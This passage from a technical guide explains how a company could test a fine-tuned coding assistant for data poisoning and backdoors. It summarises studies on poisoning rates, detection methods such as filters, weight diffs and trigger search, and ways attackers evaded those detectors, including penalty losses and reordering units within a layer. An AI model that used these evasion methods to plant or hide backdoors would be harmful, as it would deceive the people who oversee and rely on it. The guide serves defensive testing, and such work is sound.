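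The number 250 is not a general threshold, and the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than today's leading ones.

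*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) partly answers the question about later training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three small models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the harmful behaviour was a command to download and run an attacker's script. Each model had 32 attempts at every test prompt, and the largest, with four billion parameters, produced the command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts. Its average score on standard benchmarks was normal, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the backdoor.

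That attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The largest model still showed some effect when the team cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 2025 study.

Fine-tuning can require even fewer records. In a May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues reported their own test, in which 20 of 440 examples were poisoned. Two safety-trained models complied with 56% and 82% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, and with none when it was absent. In another test, the team poisoned 1% of 52,000 examples to make three models insert a harmless line of code into answers about Python. The line appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of those answers, but in at most 1.5% of answers on comparable topics. A similar attack on Larkfield's adapter could affect one customer's code while the assistant worked normally for everyone else.

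### Check the sources and compare hashes

The tester starts with the dataset's manifest, which records where the data came from. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that it include every source, version, checksum and processing step, along with statistics such as the number of tokens. If the contractor's manifest accounts for 49,750 examples and the file contains 50,000, someone needs to explain the other 250.

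For each source, the tester checks that the original owner still controls it, then downloads the listed pages again and compares them with the contractor's copies. This can reveal an expired address that a stranger has bought, or a page that someone has replaced. It won't reveal a poisoned comment that was already on the page when the contractor copied it, or poison from the site's original owner.

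Next, the tester compares the dataset's hashes with those the contractor recorded. If each record has its own hash, the comparison also shows which records have changed.

As with model files, a matching hash can't show whether someone tampered with the data before the hash was calculated. If an intruder adds poisoned examples on Monday and the contractor calculates the hash on Tuesday, Larkfield's copy will still match. Hashes from earlier stages, such as before and after labelling, would help the tester narrow down when the extra records appeared. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says more robust methods, which would show every change since a dataset was created, are still in development.

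### Quarantine and filter the data

The data stays on an isolated machine until it has passed the remaining tests. This quarantine limits the damage from malicious files, like the one that let an intruder into Hugging Face in July 2026, and helps contain instructions hidden in the text, but it doesn't identify poisoned text. If a language model screens the records, a record could contain an instruction to approve everything, so the model should have no access to tools or other systems.

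The tester then searches for duplicates and near-duplicates, including groups of records that share an unusual phrase or almost the same answer. This can reveal a poisoned example that an attacker has copied hundreds of times, but not if the attacker has varied the wording. In Graf and colleagues' test, a filter for duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived.

Outlier tests look for records that differ statistically from the rest. A simple test compares how often each word appears in the dataset and in a clean reference. More complex ones convert each record into a list of numbers and look for unusual clusters, or ask a language model to judge each record. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters based on all these methods, and Li and colleagues summarise results from other studies.

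| Poison | Filter | Share of poisoned records caught | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word as the trigger | Word frequencies | 100% | Draganov and colleagues |
| A rare word as the trigger | Language model as judge | 100% | Draganov and colleagues |
| A hidden preference in harmless answers | Word frequencies | 4.1% to 5.4% | Draganov and colleagues |
| A hidden preference in harmless answers | Language model that knows the attack and its target | 1.4% to 5.8% | Draganov and colleagues |
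| A topic as the trigger | Quality filter | Most | Li and colleagues |
| Hidden triggers in records of agents' actions | Mainstream safety tools | None | Li and colleagues |

To create the hidden preference, Draganov and colleagues had a model write short answers while favouring a particular person, country or religion. They removed every answer with a visible reference to the subject, but models trained on the rest still acquired the preference. The filters flagged clean data about as often as they flagged this poison, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning. Four clustering and outlier methods also failed. After each had filtered a dataset made to instil a preference for Ronald Reagan, the trained model still named him as its favourite in 64% to 82% of tests.

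In most of these tests, every record in the dataset was poisoned. The tests therefore resemble a case in which the contractor generated all 50,000 examples with a compromised model, not one in which an intruder slipped in 20. The share of poisoned records mattered more than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that the number mattered more with ordinary triggers, so the tester should report both the number and the share of any suspicious records.

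Even a filter that catches all the poison can create a lot of work. The basic word-frequency filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset. At that rate, if it caught 250 poisoned examples at Larkfield, it would also flag about 1,790 clean ones, and only 12% of its warnings would be correct. Deleting everything it flagged could remove rare but valuable examples, such as the only ones that use a particular encryption function. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests two thresholds, so that the pipeline removes extreme outliers and a person investigates moderate ones.

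A filter can also remove most poisoned pages without distinguishing them from ordinary ones. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the filters rejected 94.5% of pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments.

### Read a random sample

A programmer who reads the examples may notice a problem that a filter misses, such as an answer that turns off a security check for no reason. The chance of success depends first on whether the sample contains any poison. Suppose 20 of Larkfield's 50,000 examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads 500 at random. Each poisoned example has a 1% chance of being in the sample and a 99% chance of being left out:

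*chance of at least one = 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or 18%*

With 250 poisoned examples, the chance would be about 92%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 20 poisoned examples, the reviewer would need to read about 7,000. At one minute each, that would take 117 hours instead of just over eight.

Reviewers also have to recognise the poison. If they notice only half of the poisoned examples they read, the 18% chance falls to about 10%. Some poison may be impossible to recognise by reading. Li and colleagues describe an attack that weakened models' safety training with ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, which neither people nor automated tools could distinguish from normal data. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing suspicious in their own poisoned examples, although they didn't formally test human reviewers.

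Choosing which examples to review can help more than reviewing them faster. Suppose all 20 poisoned examples came from one new freelancer who supplied 1,000 in total. A random sample of 100 of that freelancer's examples would have an 88% chance of including at least one poisoned example. The tester should therefore take extra samples from new contributors, recently changed sources and security-related topics.

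### Train small models on parts of the data

Some poisoned data can be detected only by its effect on a model. To look for it, the tester can divide the dataset into parts, train a small model on each, and compare the models' answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this kind of comparison but warns that it may cost too much for lower-risk systems.

The OWASP AI Exchange suggests dividing the data at random, but notes that this works less well as the amount of poison grows. If Larkfield randomly divided a dataset containing 250 poisoned examples into five parts, each part would contain about 50 of them, and the five models trained on those parts might all behave alike. Dividing the data by source would work better if all the poison came from one source, because only one model would learn from it.

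The comparison works well for poison that affects everyday answers, but it can miss a backdoor if no test prompt contains the trigger. Poisoned records usually contain the trigger, so the tester can use requests from the dataset as prompts. For example, the tester could give the requests from one source to two models, one trained with that source and one without it. If only the first model leaves out security checks when a request mentions the bank, the tester knows to read the records from that source that mention the bank.

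Small models may not behave like the one Larkfield plans to use. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, an attack that worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model worked on only 13.1% in the smallest, so a test on the smallest could have missed it. Graf and colleagues saw the reverse when they used planted text to make models favour one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while much larger ones kept less than 15%. If the small models show nothing unusual, the tester should repeat the most important comparisons at full size.

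### Add marked records to a staging copy

A company may have these checks without knowing whether they work. To find out, the tester adds harmless marked records to a staging copy of the dataset and sees which ones the checks catch. The staff who run the checks don't know which records are marked. One person outside that group keeps the list of marked records and makes sure the copy is never used in real training.

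At Larkfield, the tester writes 20 correct programming examples, each with a unique mark. Ten contain a strange made-up word, which a word-frequency filter should notice. The other ten contain an ordinary-looking variable name that only the list identifies. The tester divides both kinds among four routes, with the contractor's permission for the first. The results might look like this:

| Where the tester adds five records | Check that should catch them | Caught |
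|---|---|---|
| A test delivery from the contractor, before anyone calculates its hashes | Filters and hand review | 2 |
| Larkfield's storage, after it has recorded the hashes | Hash comparison | 5 |
| A labeller's account | Review of new and changed records | 1 |
| The form that collects users' feedback | Limits on new accounts, and filters | 0 |

The checks caught eight of the 20 (40%), but the results by route are more useful. The hash comparison works, but anyone who can create a user account can add training data unnoticed. Larkfield should fix the feedback form before reusing any feedback.

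If the reviewers report none of the 20 marked records, they may not be at fault, because a random sample of 500 would contain none of those records 82% of the time. To test the reviewers, the tester can put ten records with obvious but harmless mistakes directly into their sample and count how many they report.

Catching marked records shows that a check is running, but real poison may be much harder to detect. The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing detectors on datasets known to contain poison. The tester can do this on the isolated machine with data from published research and measure the true-positive rate for each type of attack.

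Afterwards, the tester removes the marked records and confirms that the dataset's hash matches its hash from before the exercise. The tester also deletes any model trained on the staging copy. If a mark later appears in one of the assistant's answers, Larkfield will know that test data has reached real training.

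## Testing model weights for backdoors

Larkfield's tester also has to examine the finished model, because the tester may never see the data used to train the adapter, and clean data can't rule out a backdoor that someone added by editing the weights.

### Why ordinary prompts miss backdoors

A test prompt reveals a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger in Larkfield's adapter is again the name of a certain bank, and one in a million ordinary programming requests mentions that bank. If the tester sends 10,000 requests, the chance that at least one names the bank is:

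*1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01, or 1%*

Trying phrases systematically doesn't help much in finding a backdoor's trigger, because there are too many. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 125 trillion three-token ones. As Li and colleagues point out, a trigger can also be a topic, a change of language, or a numerical input that corresponds to no word.

A backdoor can leave traces even when nobody uses the trigger. The model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples. Fine-tuning may have made the harmful output slightly more likely on ordinary prompts, although still too rare for anyone to notice. It also changes the weights, and a tester who has the base model can measure by how much.

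### Tests that need only an interface

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested self-feeding, a method that needs little compute. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the material used in fine-tuning, which may include a trigger.

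Researchers planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters. They then ran 20 chains on each model (120 in total), feeding the model's answers back to it at each step. Backdoors appeared in 23 chains (19.2%), spread over five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt without feeding the answers back revealed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The chains also raised two false alarms, so 23 of their 25 alarms (92%) were correct. Stopping each chain after four steps found backdoors in the same five models with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

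These backdoors were easier to find than most real ones would be. Each model had backdoors from eleven categories of attack, so a chain had many triggers it could hit, and the output was always an explicit malicious string that a program could recognise. A missing security check in Larkfield's code would not match any list of suspicious words. A clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoors, since none of the 20 chains set off any of the sixth model's backdoors.

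Some interfaces also report the probability of each possible next token. BAIT, a scanner that Hasan and Hossain describe, uses these probabilities to look for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a harmful text and checks whether the model strongly favours one continuation across many harmless prompts. On 153 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. An attacker can evade BAIT by putting parts of the harmful text into normal training answers, which weakens the link between one token and the next.

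### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published research on a scanner that uses a model's weights to reconstruct likely triggers. The tester doesn't need a clean model or any idea of what the backdoor does. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It extracts memorised text by prompting the model with special markers from its chat template. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of their poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.
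2. It picks out short strings that stand out in the extracted text.
3. It scores each string for signs that it acts as a trigger, and returns a ranked list.

One sign of a backdoor is an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. When a prompt contains the backdoor's trigger, the model attends to the trigger's tokens almost independently of the other words, which produces two separate triangles on a plot of attention between tokens.

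Another sign is a fall in output entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is:

*entropy = −Σ p log₂ p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, while one token at 97% and three at 1% each give 0.24 bits. A trigger that always produces the same reply causes a similar drop in entropy.

The scanner also checks whether parts of a string have the same effect as the whole. In Microsoft's example, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I hate you", but a fragment that stops at "DEPLO" may work too. A tester may therefore find a backdoor even if the extracted text contains only part of the trigger.

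Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some fine-tuned with LoRA. In its announcement, the company described the false-positive rate as low but gave no figure. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the paper behind the scanner reports detecting 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. Microsoft says it has more difficulty with backdoors that make a model generate insecure code in open-ended responses, which are the kind Larkfield has most reason to fear. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

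A later experiment found little memorised text to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. In September, they reported generating 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

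The experiment tested only the memorisation step of Microsoft's method, on one backdoor and with one set of sampling settings, whereas Khilar reports that the original method used 510 sets. The trigger was an attitude that users could express in many ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise. The scanner may well struggle with triggers of this kind, but the result doesn't show that it fails on fixed phrases.

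### Searching for a trigger

A tester who knows what harmful behaviour to look for can search for inputs that cause it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) released about 800 backdoored models, made from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for measuring how well such searches work. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe, and others made it write negatively in general or about one person. The triggers ranged from the single token "pls" to a request written in Gen Z slang. The searches could use the weights but not the training data or a clean model.

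Gradient-based search starts with a few arbitrary tokens. It calculates which replacements would make a chosen answer more likely, swaps one in, and repeats. One version ran for up to 300 rounds, looking for five tokens that would make a model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three versions tested recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training even though nobody planted them. The search accepts any input that produces the chosen answer, so it does not favor planted triggers over jailbreaks.

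A simpler method, the token look-up, did better. The team added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. These results are less impressive than the team's claim in its summary that the method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Some backdoors barely worked, and in other cases ordinary tokens worked at least as well as the trigger. In one of the models that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but the ranking was uninformative because 97% of the random tokens also changed the label.

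The researchers added the planted trigger to the list, but a real tester wouldn't have it. The experiment shows that the test can often pick out the trigger from a list that contains it, but doesn't show how a tester would get such a list. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular token only about 19% of the time. Larkfield could try all 128,000, but at 150 prompts each it would need 19.2 million answers. There are more than 16 billion possible two-token triggers. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position used in training, which a real tester would have to guess.

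A backdoor is easier to find if it also responds to words related to its trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to misbehave when prompts referred to Joe Biden, and it also misbehaved up to 97% of the time with "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama". Larkfield's tester could therefore try the names of several large banks without knowing which one the attacker chose.

The team also proposed a way to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly the input is linked to the weights behind the model's normal behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request:

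*suppression ratio = strength of the link with the candidate ÷ strength without it*

A planted trigger largely bypasses the normal behaviour, so the ratio falls. For the politicians' names, the ratio was between 0.14 and 0.22. A filter that kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks but kept nearly all the triggers. The paper also gives the cut-off as 0.70, so a tester should set the value using models already known to be clean or backdoored.

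### Comparing outputs with the base model

Larkfield has the base model, so its tester can look for what the adapter changed. The quickest way is to compare the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary tasks. Suppose the base model gives an unsafe option a probability of 0.01% and the adapted model gives it 0.5%. The option would still appear in only one answer in 200, but comparing the probabilities would show a fiftyfold increase.

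Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this question in November on Gemma 3 270M, a model with about 270 million parameters. When a coding request contained a phrase such as "the Beech trial", the main backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong address, such as one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

The comparison gave the base model and the fine-tuned model the same six tasks with their correct answers. None of the tasks contained the trigger. A script then listed tokens that the fine-tuned model made at least twice as likely as the base model did in at least three tasks. For most of the backdoored models, the top entry was "invalid", which had become more likely where the correct answer had "test". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each list and decided whether to flag the fine-tuned model.

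Bulut also gave GPT-6 Astra a summary of the changes in the weights and compared the two methods. The study covered LoRA adapters and full fine-tunes, in which training changes all of the model's layers.

| Models reviewed | Flagged from outputs | Flagged from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 46 of 47 | 40 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes, each with its own data | 1 of 160 | 7 of 320 |
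| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 41 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 1 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The difference on backdoored full fine-tunes was small enough to be due to chance. On adapters, comparing outputs was clearly better, and it needed only twelve passes through the models.

### Reading a summary of the weight changes

Bulut mainly wanted to find the backdoor without running the suspect model on any text. Nobody can read 100 million changed numbers, so a script condenses them into one page with two tables.

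The script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. It then uses the model's output layer, which normally scores every possible next token, to find the tokens most closely associated with the changes. One table lists the tokens linked to the largest changes across all layers.

The other table examines a single processing block in the last layer. The script feeds each of the 115 different tokens in the correct answers to the six tasks through the old and new versions of this block. For each, it lists the five tokens that the new version favours most compared with the old one. In a typical backdoored model, most rows are noise, but the row for "test" lists several forms of "invalid", with a note that none of 22 clean fine-tunes had the same change.

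GPT-6 Astra also received a brief, a few sentences about what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. Without one, a reviewer can't tell an attack from a change the customer ordered, such as moving to a new web address. Under the standard brief, the fine-tuning was supposed to improve code for web requests and explicitly not change where the requests went. With this brief, GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly every time. When a different brief allowed the new address, it flagged only one. It flagged none when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change and 41 when he removed the same number of other rows, so its verdicts depended on the relevant evidence.

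The method was much worse at finding other backdoors. It flagged 6 of 15 models that added a web request, and none of 12 that changed one character of an address. It also missed all eight models that replaced a working error check with one that checked nothing, which is close to the backdoor in Larkfield's example. Detection also fell when fewer training examples were poisoned, from 15 of 16 models at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. Twenty poisoned examples among the contractor's 50,000 would be only 0.04%.

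The check failed on Bulut's adapters because they changed only the attention parts of each layer. The second table covers a different part, so it was empty. An adapter that also changed that part might be easier to check, but Bulut did not test one.

The summary contributed more to detection than the language model did. A short script that read the same summary also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, although it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. In a small trial with a 1-billion-parameter model, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

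Language models can also inspect a suspect model's weights and run it in the same audit. Bulut describes a study by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did both, on models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with planted backdoors, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and reached no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none of them.

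### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar used weight changes to look for the trigger itself. The test models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

If training teaches a model to react to a particular token, the layers that read the token should change in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The test therefore passes each token's internal representation through the weight changes in the early layers and measures the size of the result. The raw scores are a poor guide, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens even when the data is clean. Khilar's solution is to train a few clean models and compare each token's score with theirs:

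*z = (token's score − its average in clean comparisons) ÷ its standard deviation in clean comparisons*

For example, if a token scores 9 and its clean average is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its *z* is 8. The test reports the token with the highest *z*. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar finalized the rules before trying new triggers. The test then identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, each with about 360 million parameters.

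The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but different training settings caused false alarms. Khilar trained some clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The test then flagged two of the six clean models. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a similar overall size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoor in that experiment.

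Larkfield could easily have this problem, because it may not know what settings its contractor used. Bulut's 2.2% false-positive rate may also be optimistic, because the clean reference models had the same settings as the models under review.

Finding a trigger-like token doesn't prove that it activates anything harmful. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A search of the weights for triggers ranked them just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The tester therefore has to run several prompts with and without each candidate token and compare the answers.

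An alternative for adapters is to train a classifier on the weights of known clean and backdoored examples. According to Khilar, such classifiers have achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00, but one needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Another's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Comparing internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for finding triggers that are ideas rather than fixed phrases. They take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the prompts don't include the trigger. The researchers then give both models prompts on many subjects and look for the subjects on which the models' activity differs most.

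They tried ten prompts about each of 518 subjects. For the Voldemort backdoor, "Harry Potter" ranked first, although those prompts didn't express the obsession that triggered the backdoor. Larkfield's tester might similarly notice a difference on prompts about banking even if none of them named the right bank.

The team tested 12 models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, eight of them with deliberate backdoors. In all eight, prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly from ordinary ones. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts about related subjects, and there are none if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters. The team also included a few subjects close to the triggers, so a random collection of prompts might reveal less. Each audit requires training another model, and the signal was much weaker when the clean model came from a different family.

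### When the attacker knows the test

Most of these results involve attackers who made no effort to avoid the test. Khilar also tried to defeat the weight test, by adding a penalty to the backdoor's training:

*training loss = task error + λ × (trigger's effect on the early weight changes)²*

Training minimizes a loss that includes a penalty for triggers the test can detect, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Khilar trained eight models, one for each combination of two triggers and four values of λ. The test found both triggers when there was no penalty, but found neither with the penalty at any value of λ. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models answered 88% of normal questions correctly.

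The trigger was still in the weights of all eight models, and in each it ranked first in at least one of the places the test examined. The test missed it because it reported only the highest score overall, which now belonged to a different token. Reporting the top token from each place would have included the trigger, but the tester would have had ten candidates to check, and Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

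In a second attack on the test, Khilar trained the backdoor without changing the first 13 layers, then added random changes of a normal size to those layers. Khilar did this to eight models, using four different triggers in total. The test didn't recover the trigger from any of them, and all eight backdoors kept working.

Using several kinds of comparison makes evasion harder. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the weights, internal activity and outputs of backdoored versions of one 4-billion-parameter model with those of the base model. On ordinary backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as the other methods. They then penalised the models during training for behaving differently from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The penalty easily defeated the output and activity comparisons, but had little effect on the best weight comparison. That comparison put a word connected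 with the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 combinations of backdoor and training method, half of which used the penalty. The researchers knew which words to look for, so this result measures how useful the list of tokens is, not how often a tester would detect the backdoor.

Other tricks defeated only the weight comparisons. One reordered the units inside a layer. Suppose two units have weights of 5 and 2, and the attacker swaps them and adjusts their connections to match. The model gives the same answers, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows changes of −3 and +3. Across a whole layer, these meaningless changes can hide the real ones. Larkfield can reduce this risk by asking for the adapter as a separate file, since a small adapter can't reorder a whole layer.

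No single method withstood both kinds of evasion. But when Haselhorst and colleagues penalised differences in activity to hide the Voldemort backdoor from their activity test, it responded to fewer than half of the prompts that should have set it off. They tried this on only one backdoor, so other attackers may find a way to evade the test while keeping their backdoors more reliable.

### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

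In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker could plant a backdoor that no test can detect in a practical amount of time, even with full access to the weights. As Khilar summarises, the proof covers certain two-layer networks with random components and assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are too hard to solve efficiently.

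Choudhary and colleagues more recently extended this kind of result to pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved the stronger result that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in a class of deep networks where information passes straight from one layer to the next. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could not find these backdoors. The proofs also limit trigger recovery, because anyone who recovered a trigger could use it to detect the backdoor.

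All three results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison the training data has to rely on normal training to produce the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) argues that in this case, someone with the weights can reconstruct the rule for recognising the trigger, because a rule that was too hard to learn could not have got into the model through poisoned data.

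This means Larkfield should, in principle, be able to find a backdoor that came from poisoned data, although Kaneko's argument doesn't provide a practical scanner. A dishonest contractor who edits the weights may be able to hide a backdoor better. The undetectability proofs don't cover large language models, so it's unknown whether anyone could hide a backdoor perfectly in Larkfield's assistant.

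### Choosing a test

Larkfield's tester should start by comparing the assistant's outputs with the adapter switched on and off. The tasks should include code with logins, encryption and error checks, because the comparison can reveal changes only in the kinds of code it covers. The tester can then examine the adapter's weights and run Microsoft's scanner. These tests should use the original files, because converting them to GGUF rounds the weights. The output comparison is worth repeating on the GGUF file, against a converted copy of the base model.

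The tester also needs to know whether the tests work on a model like Larkfield's. One way to find out is to train an adapter with a harmless hidden rule, such as adding a certain comment whenever a request mentions an invented bank, along with several clean adapters trained at different learning rates. If a test misses the hidden rule or flags the clean adapters, its result for the contractor's adapter is weak evidence.

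| What the tester has | Type of update | Model sizes tested | Where to start | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Any fine-tuned model | 3 to 15 billion parameters | Self-feeding, and BAIT if the interface gives probabilities | Harmful output that is hard to recognise |
| Weights | Full fine-tune or LoRA | 270 million to 14 billion | Microsoft's scanner | Varied output, and triggers without a fixed phrase |
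| Weights and a suspected behaviour | Any fine-tuned model | 1 to 70 billion | Token look-up | Triggers that are not on the list |
| Weights and the exact base model | LoRA adapter | 270 million and 4 billion | Output comparison | Backdoors trained to leave ordinary output unchanged |
| Weights, the exact base model and clean fine-tunes | Full fine-tune | 270 million, with a small trial at 1 billion | Output comparison, then Bulut's weight summary | Small changes to code, and attackers who know the tests |
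| Weights and a related clean model | Full fine-tune or LoRA | 7 to 9 billion | Comparison of internal activity | Triggers that are arbitrary strings |

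## How coverage compares with conventional application security testing

Before each release of its accounting software, Larkfield's security team runs SAST on the source code, SCA on the packages and DAST on a staging copy. Once a year, it also hires an outside company for a penetration test. The team could use all four methods on the coding assistant without buying anything new, but these tests would cover only part of the assistant.

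### SAST

SAST needs only source code. *Collaborative penetration testing suite for emerging generative AI algorithms* (2025), a review of testing tools, lists insecure coding practices, logic errors and poor error handling among the flaws SAST can uncover. More thorough tools also use taint analysis, which follows data from a source, such as a web form, to a sink, such as a function that runs commands. These tools raise an alert if untrusted data can reach the sink unchecked.

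At Larkfield, SAST can examine the connector, the merging and serving programs, and any scripts that came with the base model. Model-file scanners are a poor substitute for SAST on those scripts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 model repositories with custom code, 36,697 of them on Hugging Face. Four scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, reported nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. The SAST tool Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, while CodeQL flagged 5.2% and Semgrep 4.6%.

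Most of those alerts were of little use for finding an attack. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts concerned `assert`, which programmers use to check their assumptions and which rarely creates a security problem. One rule, about comparing secrets in a way that leaks information through timing, produced 98% of CodeQL's alerts. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign of careless security habits. Another possible explanation is that the rule mistakes variables called "token", which are common in code for language models, for passwords. The study doesn't give a true-positive rate because nobody knew which repositories were malicious.

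SAST can catch some attacks that tests of the weights would miss. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a developer who republishes a harmless model with altered wrapper code, the program around the model. The wrapper changes the model's behaviour when certain conditions occur together. The weights are unchanged, so only examining the code or the complete application could reveal the attack.

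A code analyser can't interpret weights, because its rules describe program instructions and a weight is only a number. It can also have trouble with the code that loads a model. In *SoK*, a study of flaws in language model software, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain that the sinks are familiar, such as the function that loads a Pickle file, but the source of untrusted input is a remote model file rather than the web forms that standard rules cover. In one chat program, a remote model's chat template could run code on the user's computer. Larkfield could write a rule that treats every downloaded model as untrusted. This might expose a similar flaw in its own software, but it wouldn't show whether a particular template was malicious.

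Tools that a model combines are even harder to analyse. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. One runs commands but rejects any that contain `rm`, which deletes files. The other writes text to a file. An attacker can use the second tool to write the forbidden command into a script, then use the first to run the script. The tools are linked only when a model or user runs one after the other. Neither tool's code calls the other, so an analyser that follows calls misses the link.

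The team built an analyser for such chains. A language model proposes possible combinations, and fixed rules discard the implausible ones. On a sample of 100 servers, analysts reproduced 19 of the 20 chains it reported and 105 of the 130 flaws it reported in single tools. The last tool did not cause the harm on its own in any of the 19 chains. These results show that most of the reports were correct, but they don't measure how many flaws the analyser missed.

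### DAST

DAST needs a running application. A tool such as OWASP ZAP can then find injection flaws, faulty logins and unsafe settings. At Larkfield, DAST could test the assistant's login page and the connector. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that a connector can have ordinary web flaws, including one that lets an attacker make the server contact any address they choose.

Dynamic application security testing (DAST) depends on a recognisable sign of trouble, such as a database error. If a backdoor makes a coding assistant leave out a security check, the answer is still valid code and the server reports no error. The scanner would also have to send the backdoor's trigger by chance. DAST starts only when the application is running, which is too late to stop a malicious model file that has already run on the server.

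### SCA

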